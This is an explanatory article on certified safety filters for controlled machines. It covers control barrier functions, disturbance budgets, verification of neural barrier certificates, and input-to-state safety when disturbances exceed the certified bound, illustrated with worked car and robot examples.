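# Certified safety filters when real perturbations exceed the certified budget

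## What does a certified safety filter promise?

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it steers. The controller proposes an action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, and the filter checks whether the action is safe and replaces it if not. Engineers want filters because many of the best-performing controllers, including neural networks that have learned to drive or fly from data, are too complicated to prove safe. Testing is not a practical substitute for proof. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol et al., 2026) cites estimates that an automated car would need hundreds of millions of miles of test driving to show an acceptable failure rate. A filter is easier to prove safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) points out that the filter's proof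 gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not redo it when they change the controller.

The controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

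A certified safety filter comes with a mathematical proof that the machine will never reach certain states. The proof has conditions, including a limit on perturbations such as gusts, pushes, worn parts, and errors in the model.

### One action through the loop

Control engineers call the controller under supervision the nominal controller, and the physical system the plant. Sensors report the state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed that is enough to predict what the plant will do next. The nominal controller reads x and proposes an action u_nom. The filter reads x and u_nom and sends the plant an action u, which equals u_nom unless the filter intervenes. The plant moves, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

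*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides a filter into a monitor, which checks whether the nominal controller's proposed action is safe; an intervention scheme, which changes the action; and a fallback policy, a controller designed only to keep the plant safe. The simplest intervention scheme switches control to the fallback policy when the plant reaches the edge of safety. This leaves the nominal controller as much freedom as possible, but the plant can jerk back and forth if that controller keeps steering toward the edge. The usual alternative changes the proposed action only as much as needed to keep the plant safe.

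Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car driving straight at a wall. Let p be the distance to the wall in metres, v the speed towards it, and u the acceleration, which the engine and brakes limit to between −1 and 1 m/s². The failure set contains the states the system must never reach, which here are those with p < 0, where the car is in or beyond the wall.

Keeping out of the failure set at this moment is not enough. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but no braking will save it. The filter has to keep the car among the states from which it can still stop. At full braking the car needs v²/2 metres, so these are the states with p ≥ v²/2. In these symbols, the function that Hobbs and colleagues give for an approaching car is

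h = 2p − v².

This h is a barrier function, meaning a function of the state that is negative on the failure set and chosen so that the system stays safe as long as h stays at or above zero. The states with h ≥ 0 form the certified region, and the certificate guarantees that the system can be kept safe starting from any of them. At 50 metres from the wall, the region includes every speed up to 10 m/s.

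The proof relies on forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in a set never leaves it. Checking this directly would require examining every possible future path of the car. By Mitio Nagumo's theorem, it is enough to check that the controller keeps h from falling at the edge of the set, where h = 0.

### The barrier condition and the nearest allowed action

Suppose the plant obeys x' = f(x) + g(x)u. Here x' is the rate of change of the state, f describes how the plant moves by itself, and g describes how the action affects it. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), where ∇h is the gradient, the vector of slopes of h in each direction of the state. The barrier condition requires

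∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often simply a multiple of h. Deep inside the certified region h is large, the right-hand side is very negative, and almost any action will do. Nearer the edge h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's requirement. If every state in the region has at least one action within the input limits that satisfies the condition, h is a *control barrier function*.

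In each cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u within the input limits, subject to the barrier condition.

The cost is quadratic in u and the condition is linear in u. If the input limits are also linear, such as a simple cap on force, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a formula for the solution without input limits. It uses the slack a = ∇h·(f + g u_nom) + α(h), the margin by which the proposed action u_nom satisfies the condition. If a is zero or more, the filter leaves u_nom unchanged. Otherwise, it moves u_nom in the direction that raises h fastest, just far enough to bring the slack to zero.

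For the car, with α(h) = h, the condition is u ≤ h/(2v) − 1. At 50 metres and 9 m/s, h = 19 and the limit is about 0.06 m/s². If the nominal controller proposes full acceleration, the filter sends 0.06 instead, which barely changes the speed. If it proposes gentle braking at −0.2, the filter lets that through. At the same distance and 10 m/s, the limit is −1, so the filter allows only full braking.

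Wang and colleagues state the theorem behind this. Any controller that satisfies the barrier condition throughout the region keeps the system inside it, provided the action does not jump from one state to the next and the gradient of h is nowhere zero on the region's edge.

The hard part is finding h. One line of algebra was enough for the car, but nobody has such a formula for most machines. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, write that designing one by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck", and that the established numerical methods handle only polynomial equations and work poorly with many state variables. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as the barrier function h, which is then called a neural certificate. (Dawson and colleagues use the opposite sign, with h at or below zero on the safe side, so their inequalities are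 reversed.) Training makes the condition hold at the sampled states, and a separate program, a verifier, has to prove it for all the states in between.

### Adding a disturbance

In the equation above the plant does exactly what the model predicts. Real plants do not, so engineers add a disturbance d:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ δ.

The rate of change of h now contains an extra term, ∇h·d. Nobody knows d in advance, so the condition has to hold for the worst one. Among all disturbances of size δ, the worst points directly against the gradient, and it lowers the rate by δ‖∇h‖. That gives the robust barrier condition, which Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, write out for linear plants and which has the same form here:

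∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − δ‖∇h(x)‖ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The perturbation budget is the set of all disturbances with norm at most δ. Only the constraint in the quadratic program changes, becoming tighter. The extra term is largest where h is steep, because a given disturbance changes h the most there. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) splits the term according to where the disturbance enters. The term is the disturbance's bound times ‖∇h‖, as above, if it acts directly on the state, and its bound times ‖∇h g‖ if it acts through the actuators.

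A wind pushing the car towards the wall enters the dynamics in the same place as the engine's force, so the ‖∇h g‖ version applies. Suppose the wind adds at most 0.2 m/s². The old function 2p − v² no longer guarantees safety. If the car brakes fully from 10 m/s at 50 metres, its net deceleration is only 0.8 m/s², and it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The function h = 1.6p − v² works for this budget because it assumes a net deceleration of 0.8 m/s². Its certified region is smaller, so the highest certified speed at 50 metres drops from 10 to 8.9 m/s.

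The certified region is a set of states, and the perturbation budget is a set of disturbances. Enlarging the budget shrinks the region, as the car example shows, so a filter's certified bound means little without the corresponding region. The car's sensors measure p and v, so the filter can compute h in every cycle, and a negative value means the car has left the region. However, the basic loop does not measure the wind. If the wind doubles to 0.4 m/s², the filter's calculation at a given distance and speed does not change.

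The two main ways to build a certificate are barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Reachability treats safety as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the plant out of the failure set, and an opponent, which picks disturbances from the budget to drive the plant in. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The value function V(x) is the smallest value l will ever reach from x if both sides play optimally. In discrete time it satisfies V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }, which a computer can solve by working backwards over a grid of states. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest region that can be certified for that budget, since the opponent can force a failure from any state outside it. A barrier function usually certifies only part of this region. The grid grows exponentially with the number of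 state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six, so researchers also train neural networks to approximate V. A filter can use V as its monitor, passing an action if V stays at or above zero after the worst disturbance in the budget.

### The guarantee as a conditional

A certified safety filter promises that the system never reaches the failure set if the system starts inside the certified region, the model describes the plant, every disturbance stays within the budget, the plant can carry out any action within the stated input limits, and the certificate satisfies its condition everywhere in the region. Each condition matters, as the example of the car certified for a wind of 0.2 m/s² shows.

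1. The start state. A car at 50 metres doing 9.5 m/s is outside the region. It may well stop in time on a calm day, but the certificate does not cover it.
2. The model. Brakes that respond half a second late make a different car from the one in the equation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that when the real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Engineers can count modelling error as part of d, but then it uses up budget that would otherwise cover wind.
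3. The budget. The proof covers a wind of 0.2 and has nothing to say about 0.21.
4. The input limits. On a wet road that cuts braking to 0.7 m/s², a car doing 8.9 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop, even with no wind.
5. The certificate. If h is a neural network and the condition fails in some small pocket of states, the theorem does not apply, and the car can leave the region through that pocket.

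The guarantee also depends on conditions that a short statement of the theorem tends to leave out. The usual analysis assumes that the filter solves its quadratic program instantly. Ogri and colleagues show that an action that satisfied the condition when the computation began may violate it by the time the plant receives it, and that the previous action keeps running in the meantime. They tighten the constraint by a margin that grows with the delay. The filter also needs to know the state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements, along with a fallback for cycles in which the optimisation fails.

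Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only establishes conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure, just as makers of automated cars declare the roads and weather their cars can handle. They therefore reject some critics' objection that this line of work sets an impossible standard of "absolute safety". Their argument seems right, but someone still has to show that the conditions hold in the field. Hess and colleagues describe the two usual ways of dealing with disturbances beyond the specification: exclude them as outside the operating conditions, or show that they are sufficiently rare. Neither lets an operator predict what the filter will do when such a disturbance occurs.

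A disturbance beyond the budget cancels the guarantee but doesn't imply a crash. The car may have been far from the wall. The system may also leave its safe region by only a small amount, and a weaker property called input-to-state safety bounds how far.

### Missed unsafe actions and unnecessary interventions

A filter can make two kinds of error. A missed unsafe action is one that the filter passes even though safety can no longer be kept under the perturbation that actually occurs. An unnecessary intervention overrides an action that would have been safe. Hobbs and colleagues treat unnecessary interventions as a separate design problem and call their absence "nuisance freedom". Hsu and colleagues describe a theoretical ideal, the perfect safety filter, that overrides only actions that could take the system out of the largest safe region, but they add that nobody can compute it for most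 robots of practical interest.

As long as all its conditions hold, the guarantee rules out missed unsafe actions, but it does not limit unnecessary interventions. A filter that never let the car move would satisfy it. Suppose there is no wind and the car, certified for 0.2, is at 50 metres doing 8.5 m/s. It could stop in 36 metres, but the filter still requires braking of at least 0.54 m/s² because it has to allow for wind up to the certified limit.

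If the wind blows at 0.4, twice the budget, when the car is 50 metres from the wall and moving at 7.7 m/s, full braking would still stop the car with about 0.6 metres to spare. The nominal controller proposes coasting, and the filter allows it because the car would need only 37 metres to stop at the certified wind limit. After a tenth of a second of coasting, the car needs 49.9 metres to stop but has only 49.2. It can no longer avoid the wall, even though h is still well above zero. A filter certified for 0.4 would have required almost full braking instead of allowing the car to coast, but its highest certified speed at 50 metres would have been 7.7 m/s rather than 8.9, even in weaker winds.

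## How is a neural filter certified, and where does the budget enter?

For the car, a line of algebra proves the barrier condition. The distance p falls at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate u, so h = 2p − v² changes at the rate −2v − 2vu. Under full braking, u = −1, that rate is zero, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the certified region. A neural certificate with thousands of weights has no such simple proof, so it needs both training and a verifier.

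### Training against counterexamples

Training and verification usually alternate in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies this loop to two simulated tasks, bringing a pendulum upright and docking a small spacecraft with another. Both systems move in discrete time steps, and the controller is also a neural network.

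Their certificate V has the opposite sign to h. It is at most 1 on the starting states and is 1.2 on the failure set, and the controller must make it fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. Because V starts at 1 or lower and only falls, it never reaches 1.2, so the system stays out of the failure set. Since V cannot fall forever, the system also reaches the goal. A controller with such a proof could serve as a filter's fallback policy.

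The loop runs as follows.

1. Train a controller by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Then train a first version of V while holding the controller fixed.
2. Sample states and add up the amounts by which they break the conditions. This sum is the loss. For the falling condition, a state x contributes max(0, ε − (V(x) − V(next state))).
3. Adjust both networks together until the loss is zero, so that every sampled state satisfies the conditions.
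4. Ask the verifier for a counterexample, meaning any state in the region that breaks a condition.
5. If it returns one, sample more states from a small ball around it, since its neighbours probably break the condition too. Add them to the data with a heavier weight and go back to step 3.
6. If no counterexample exists, stop. The verifier has proved the conditions for the whole region.

In the docking experiments that finished, the loop took three to nine rounds. Wang, Wu and Singh weighted the counterexamples 100 to 1,000 times as heavily as the original samples. Heavy weights helped training converge, but excessive weights made the result less robust, probably because the networks overfitted the counterexamples.

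The loop isn't guaranteed to end. Wang, Wu and Singh stop it after twelve hours, and a run that reaches this limit doesn't establish whether a certificate exists. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, add that the loop typically needs specially designed starting networks and can produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend training directly on the verifier's output. Their verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on how well a condition holds over a small region, and this bound varies smoothly enough with the network's weights for gradient methods to raise it. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, this training produced a network that took a fifth of the time to verify.

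### What the verifier has to prove

For a barrier function h, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the task as one formula with two parts:

- At every state in the failure set, h < 0.
- At every other state, either h < 0 or some action within the input limits satisfies the barrier condition.

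"Every state" means every state in a bounded box that the engineer chooses. The certified region has a curved edge defined by the network, but verifiers such as the one Li and colleagues describe accept only boxes. The words "either h < 0" let them check the whole box while ignoring the states that the certificate doesn't cover. Finding "some action" is easy because the condition is linear in u, so the best action is always at a corner of the input limits, which for the car means full throttle or full braking.

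A network that outputs −1 everywhere satisfies both parts of the formula, but its certified region contains no states. An engineer who needs the machine to start from particular states therefore also has to require that h ≥ 0 at all of them.

The second part of the formula is the hard one because it contains the product ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u). By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries change with the state. The condition multiplies this gradient by the dynamics, which may contain sines, squares or exponentials.

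Bounding the gradient and the dynamics separately can easily leave the sign of their product undetermined. Suppose each lies between −1 and 1 over some region. These bounds show only that the product also lies between −1 and 1. But if both equal x, the product is x², which is never negative. Separate bounds don't capture the fact that the two factors rise and fall together. Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this, because the bounds on each side then show that the factors have the same sign.

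In discrete time, the falling condition compares V at two successive states instead of using its gradient, so the verifier has to follow each state through the controller, the dynamics and then V again. Wang, Wu and Singh use Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks. Where the dynamics contain sines, they enclose each sine curve between straight-line bounds.

### Proof by straight-line bounds

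Linear bound propagation replaces every nonlinear function in the network with a pair of straight lines, one above it and one below. The most common one, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 3, a line from 0 at the left end to 3 at the right end stays above the function, and the constant 0 stays below it. At an input of 0, the upper line is at 0.75 while the true output is 0, so the method loses some precision.

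Sums of linear functions are linear, so the bounds can be passed from layer to layer until two linear functions of the state bound the network's output from above and below over the whole region. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at one of the corners, so a guaranteed minimum for the output is easy to compute.

Vertovec and colleagues extend this to the gradient. They enclose the slope of each neuron between lines as well, and then have to multiply the layers together. For that they use an inequality due to Garth McCormick. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and multiplying out gives

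ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀.

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the product that is linear in a and b. The method encloses f and g by first-order approximations with a proven error limit, then applies the same inequality again to obtain a linear function that lies below the left side of the barrier condition throughout the region.

If the minimum of that function is at least zero, the condition holds throughout the region. The method also computes an upper bound on the condition, and if this is negative at some state where h ≥ 0, that state is a counterexample. If neither test succeeds, the program splits the region in two along its longest edge and tests both halves. Bounds tighten as regions shrink, and a graphics processor can handle many regions at once.

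Vertovec and colleagues compared their program with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that earlier work relied on. They ran it on a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. Each row below is a separate test problem.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
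| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | n/a |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | n/a |

Four of these networks have the same size, yet their times range from under two seconds to 36 minutes. The system being steered evidently matters at least as much as the network. One reason is that the regions have to fill the state space, and dividing each axis into ten pieces gives a hundred boxes for two state variables but a million for six.

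Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues explain, applies the same idea to any function built from a long list of standard operations, including the gradient of a network. It first runs a quick search for counterexamples, then computes bounds once over the whole box, and only then starts splitting the box. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An "unknown" may mean that the certificate is wrong in a region too small for the search to find, or that it is right but the bounds are still too loose to prove it.

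### Exact proof and refutation for ReLU networks

A network of ReLU neurons is linear in pieces. It divides the state space into many flat-sided pieces, and within each one h(x) = w·x + b, with a constant gradient w. At the seams the gradient jumps and has no single value, which the usual barrier condition cannot handle. Some earlier verifiers assign it a value there by convention. Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this is not rigorous and prove a condition that does without it. For a plant x' = f(x), where f already includes the controller, the set with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if and only if

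w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every point of the edge h = 0, in every piece that the edge passes through. This is Nagumo's requirement, one flat piece at a time.

To find the edge, the algorithm takes one state where h is positive and one where h is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until its ends nearly touch. It then identifies the piece at that point and moves into each neighbouring piece that the edge also enters, repeating this from each new piece until it finds no more. This finds every piece the edge enters as long as the edge is connected.

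In each piece, the program searches for the smallest value of w·f(x) along the edge. A negative value at any point refutes the certificate. If the dynamics are linear, the search is a linear program and a computer can find the true minimum, so a minimum of zero or more proves the condition for that piece. With other dynamics the search may miss the minimum, so the program uses a solver instead. For polynomial dynamics, some solvers always reach a yes or no. For sines and exponentials, Ren and colleagues use dReal, which works to a numerical tolerance. A result of "no violation" from dReal is a proof, but a "possible violation" may not be a real one.

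Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates on four systems with two to six state variables, proving 17 and refuting 7. An older exact method, which must check every combination of pieces that meet at a point, settled only five of the 24. On the rest it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. A refutation is more useful to an engineer than an "unknown" because it shows that the network needs retraining rather than a longer verifier run. Ren and colleagues believe theirs is the first method that can refute ReLU barrier certificates. The bounds of Vertovec and colleagues can also produce counterexamples, though their tests used smooth networks.

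Because Ren and colleagues' condition is "if and only if", a violation also shows that the plant can leave the region. Vertovec and colleagues check the barrier condition throughout the certified region for one fixed α, so a violation deep inside rules out the certificate for that α, but the region may still be forward invariant.

Exact checking slows sharply as networks grow, and the largest network in these tests has two layers of 96 neurons. Ren and colleagues report running times without a unit, but on a linear system with four state variables, going from two layers of 8 neurons to two layers of 24 multiplied the time by nearly 2,900. Exact checking also covers only one fixed controller, so it suits a fallback policy. If that policy passes, a filter always has at least one safe action at the edge of the region, the one the fallback policy would take.

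### Three ways to bring in the budget

Neither Vertovec and colleagues' formula nor Ren and colleagues' condition contains a disturbance.

The verifier has to prove that an allowed action exists under the same disturbance budget that the filter will use. If the disturbance term is added only to the filter's calculation, such a proof no longer guarantees that the filter can find an allowed action. For the car, on the edge of the region for h = 2p − v², a wind of up to 0.2 m/s² tightens the condition to −2v − 2vu − 0.4v ≥ 0, which requires u ≤ −1.2. The brakes reach only −1, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution.

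**Deriving the budget from the margin.** The simplest approach leaves the proof alone and asks how much disturbance its margin can absorb. It needs the certificate's Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply V can change: moving the state by a distance r changes V by at most Lr. Suppose the verifier has proved that V falls by at least ε at every unperturbed step, so that

V(planned next state) ≤ V(x) − ε.

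A perturbation now shifts the next state by at most δ. That raises V by at most Lδ, so

V(actual next state) ≤ V(x) − ε + Lδ = V(x) − (ε − Lδ).

V still falls as long as Lδ < ε, or δ < ε/L. With ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the certificate holds for every perturbation smaller than 0.005. At δ = 0.004 the guaranteed fall shrinks from 0.01 to 0.002, so the guaranteed time to reach the goal becomes five times as long.

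These numbers come from one of Wang, Wu and Singh's docking certificates. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They train the network to keep this product at or below 1. But they measure a perturbation by its largest change in any single state variable, and with four variables, a perturbation of size δ can have a Euclidean length of up to 2δ, so L = 2.

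Only the ratio of ε to L matters, so halving V everywhere, which halves both, gains nothing. Wang, Wu and Singh therefore fix ε at the largest value for which ordinary training still succeeds, then lower L as far as training allows. When they capped L at 0.8 instead of 1, the docking run did not finish within twelve hours.

The rule is conservative for two reasons. First, the product of the norms is a tight bound only if every layer stretches the same signal as much as it can, which seldom happens. Second, the rule applies the steepest slope anywhere to every state. For the car, a wind of 0.2 lowers h at a rate of 4 when the speed is 10 m/s but only 0.4 at 1 m/s, and a rule based on one constant would use 4 at every speed. In continuous time, the robust barrier condition avoids the second problem because its term δ‖∇h(x)‖ uses the slope at x.

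The rule also has a gap when applied to these certificates. After training, Wang, Wu and Singh overwrite V with 1.2 on the failure set and −10 on the goal. This makes V jump at the edges of those sets, and no Lipschitz constant covers a jump. Suppose the planned next state lies just inside the goal, where V is −10. A small push can leave the system just outside, where V is the network's output, and the proof for the unperturbed step doesn't show that this value is lower than at the current state. The same problem can occur at the edge of the failure set, where a push may carry the system inside. The rule is sound for a certificate that is continuous everywhere, but an overwritten certificate also needs a separate check at these edges.

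**Putting the disturbance into the proof.** The verifier can instead check the falling condition for every perturbed next state within δ of the planned one. It treats the disturbance as an extra input and searches over pairs of states and disturbances. This accounts for the certificate's actual shape, including any jumps, and avoids the looseness of a single constant. It takes more computation, because each component of the disturbance adds a dimension to the search. A docking state has four variables, so perturbing all of them doubles the dimensions to eight.

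Li and colleagues give a version of this for discrete-time Lyapunov functions V, energy-like functions that fall as a system settles towards rest. The verifier proves that V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w) for every state with V at or below a level ρ, where w is the disturbance, ψ(w) measures its strength and κ is the fraction of V that the controller removes in each step. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, then V(next) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so V can rise in some steps but stays at or below ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance may add up to 0.1 to V per step.

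For continuous-time barrier functions, the equivalent step is to include −δ‖∇h(x)‖ in the condition being verified. Vertovec and colleagues already compute bounds on the gradient, so adding this term seems to require little extra work, but they do not do so in their experiments.

**Searching for the largest budget.** A verifier that gives a yes or no for one δ can also be used to find the largest δ it accepts. If the condition holds for all perturbations up to δ, it also holds for every smaller limit, so binary search works. The search tests the middle of an interval, keeps the upper half after a yes or the lower half after a no, and repeats. Ten tests shrink an interval of width 0.1 to less than 0.0001. Wang, Wu and Singh do this with Marabou, stop at a width of 0.0001 and report the lower end as the certified bound.

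For the docking certificate, with L = 2, the search gives a budget of 0.0172, more than three times the 0.005 from the Lipschitz rule. For the pendulum, where ε is 0.005 and L is at most about 4.2, the search gives 0.0084, seven times the 0.0012 from the rule. One second of full thrust changes the docking spacecraft's speed by about 0.083 m/s, and the certified disturbance in speed at every one-second step is about a fifth of that.

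Wang, Wu and Singh use the search to compare three ways of training for robustness. The first caps the Lipschitz constant, as above. The second requires V to fall by ε + Lδ instead of ε at the sampled states. The third, adversarial training, looks for the perturbation near each planned next state that raises V most and trains against it. They report one set of certified bounds and the averages of five repeated runs.

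| Training | Pendulum, first report | Pendulum, mean of five | Docking, first report | Docking, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Lipschitz cap | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Extra margin Lδ | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

In the first report, the Lipschitz cap gives a bound 5.6 times as large as ordinary training does on the pendulum. In the five-run averages the ratio is 1.7, mostly because the ordinary network in the first report was unusually weak. On docking, the cap nearly doubles the bound in both columns. A certified bound applies only to one trained network, and training the same design again can change it severalfold.

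### What a certified bound leaves open

Each method gives a lower limit on the perturbation the system can tolerate. When the search stops at 0.0172, Marabou has rejected some size at most 0.0001 larger, meaning that V fails to fall for some state and some perturbation of that size. The system may never visit that state, or V may fail to fall there once and then resume falling, long before it reaches the level of the failure set. A different certificate for the same controller might also pass at a larger size. The docking controller trained with the cap reached its goal in every simulated run at 0.03, against perturbations chosen to raise V.

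The verifier's limits can lower the certified bound further. If the verifier runs out of time at some δ, it has proved nothing there, so a careful search must treat that δ as uncertified, and the reported bound then depends partly on the computing time allowed. With the Lipschitz rule, a loose estimate of L also lowers the bound. Two filters with certified bounds of 0.005 and 0.017 may therefore be equally robust, and the bounds are comparable only if the engineers obtained them by the same method.

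The guarantee covers perturbations up to the bound, but it relies on a proof that assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, and real processors round. Larger perturbations are not covered, and the proof gives no estimate of how large one would have to be to cause a collision.

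## What happens when the disturbance is larger than the budget?

If the actuators are strong enough, a filter can fail gently. Take a robot that moves along a line towards a wall at x = 0, where x is its distance from the wall in metres. The filter sets the robot's speed u directly, and a push adds d to it, so x' = u + d. With h = x, the robust barrier condition for pushes of up to δ is

u ≥ −αx + δ.

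Let α = 2 and δ = 0.2 m/s, and suppose the nominal controller keeps steering at the wall. The filter then sends the lowest velocity the condition allows, u = −2x + 0.2. Without a push, the robot comes to rest 0.1 m short of the wall. A steady push of 0.2 m/s towards the wall uses up that margin and brings the robot to the wall at x = 0.

If the real push is 0.5 m/s, the robot's velocity is −2x − 0.3, which reaches zero at x = −0.15. If the wall is only a line on the floor, the robot settles 0.15 m beyond it. If the wall is solid, the robot hits it at 0.3 m/s. For a push D above the budget δ, the overshoot is (D − δ)/α, so it grows in proportion to the excess and doesn't jump when the push passes the budget.

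The overshoot stays small because the condition becomes stricter as x falls. At x = −0.15 it requires a speed of 0.5 m/s away from the wall, which exactly cancels the push. A larger α shrinks the overshoot but lets the robot approach faster. With α = 10, the overshoot would be 0.03 m, and the filter would allow 9.8 m/s at one metre from the wall. The robot would then have to lose nearly all of that speed in the last metre.

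### Input-to-state safety

In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) showed that a disturbed system can stay inside a "relaxation" of its safe set, a somewhat larger set around it. In *Robustness Analysis of Systems' Safety through a New Notion of Input-to-State Safety*, Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2017) modelled input-to-state safety on input-to-state stability, the standard theory of how far a disturbance can drive a system from its resting point. Their lower bound on the distance to the failure set is a term that grows with the starting distance minus a term that grows with the size of the disturbance.

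An engineer can use this inequality to find how large a disturbance the system can withstand from a given start, or how far from the failure set it has to start to withstand a given disturbance. Earlier conditions for disturbed systems required safety from every permitted start, against every disturbance in the budget. Romdlony and Jayawardhana consider this too strict, because even a tiny disturbance should be enough to cause a failure when the system starts right next to the failure set.

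Kolathaya and Ames, in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2019), put the idea in the form that most later work uses. A system is input-to-state safe if, under every disturbance of size up to D, it stays in the set

h ≥ −γ(D),

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. With no disturbance this is the original certified region, and the set expands as the disturbance grows.

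To obtain such a γ, they add a term to the barrier condition. Suppose the disturbance enters through the actuators, so that x' = f(x) + g(x)(u + d), and write L_g h for ∇h·g, which measures how strongly an action moves h. The filter enforces

∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh + ‖L_g h‖²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the engineer chooses. A smaller ε gives a stronger filter. The condition contains no δ, so the engineer doesn't need to know the largest disturbance in advance.

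The bound follows by completing the square:

1. The disturbance lowers the rate of change of h by at most ‖L_g h‖D. Writing z for ‖L_g h‖, the real rate is at least −αh + z²/ε − zD.
2. The last two terms can be rewritten as z²/ε − zD = (z/√ε − D√ε/2)² − εD²/4.
3. A square is never negative, so the rate is at least −αh − εD²/4, whatever z is.
4. At h = −εD²/(4α) this lower limit is zero, so h cannot fall any further.

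A system that starts in the certified region therefore always satisfies

h ≥ −εD²/(4α).

For the robot at the wall, L_g h = 1 and the added term is 1/ε, so ε = 5 reproduces the rule with δ = 0.2. For a push of 0.5, the formula gives h ≥ −0.156, and the robot reaches −0.15. The formula is exact at twice the budget but loose for very large pushes, because its bound on the overshoot grows with the square of the push while the true overshoot grows linearly. For a push of 2, the bound is 2.5 m, and the robot goes 0.9 m past the wall.

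The filter also has an ordinary budget, although the condition doesn't state one. Step 1 shows that the disturbance cannot outweigh the added term as long as D ≤ z/ε. Cohen, Ong and Ames (2026), in *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping*, prove that the original region stays forward invariant if D is below this value everywhere on its edge. For the robot, z/ε is 0.2, the same as the old budget. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves a similar result, in which small errors leave the original region intact and larger ones enlarge it, and applies it to sensors. A wrong state estimate changes the action the controller sends, and that change counts as d.

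### What the bound requires of the certificate

The bound depends on the barrier condition at states where h is negative, since the system enters those states. A proof for a neural certificate often doesn't cover them. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify holds automatically wherever h < 0, and Ren and colleagues check only the boundary, h = 0. Both proofs establish forward invariance under their own assumptions, but not the input-to-state bound. To get the bound, an engineer has to train and verify the network on a wider set that extends down to h = −γ(D) for the largest D of interest.

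Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds only for disturbances below a limit that depends on the lowest value h can take. Suppose h is a network whose output always lies between −1 and 1. With ε = 5 and α = 2, the formula gives h ≥ −1 for a disturbance of about 1.26. Every state satisfies this bound, including those in the failure set, so it rules out nothing for disturbances of that size or larger.

Even where the bound holds, it is in units of h, and a negative h may or may not mean a collision. Alan, Taylor and colleagues, in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), suggest designing the filter for a smaller region, so that the enlarged one still fits inside the set that must remain safe. For the robot, this means moving the line 0.156 m away from the wall. The rule becomes u ≥ −2x + 0.51, the same as for a budget of 0.51. Keeping the robot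 from hitting the wall under a push of 0.5 therefore takes about as much room as certifying the filter for that push.

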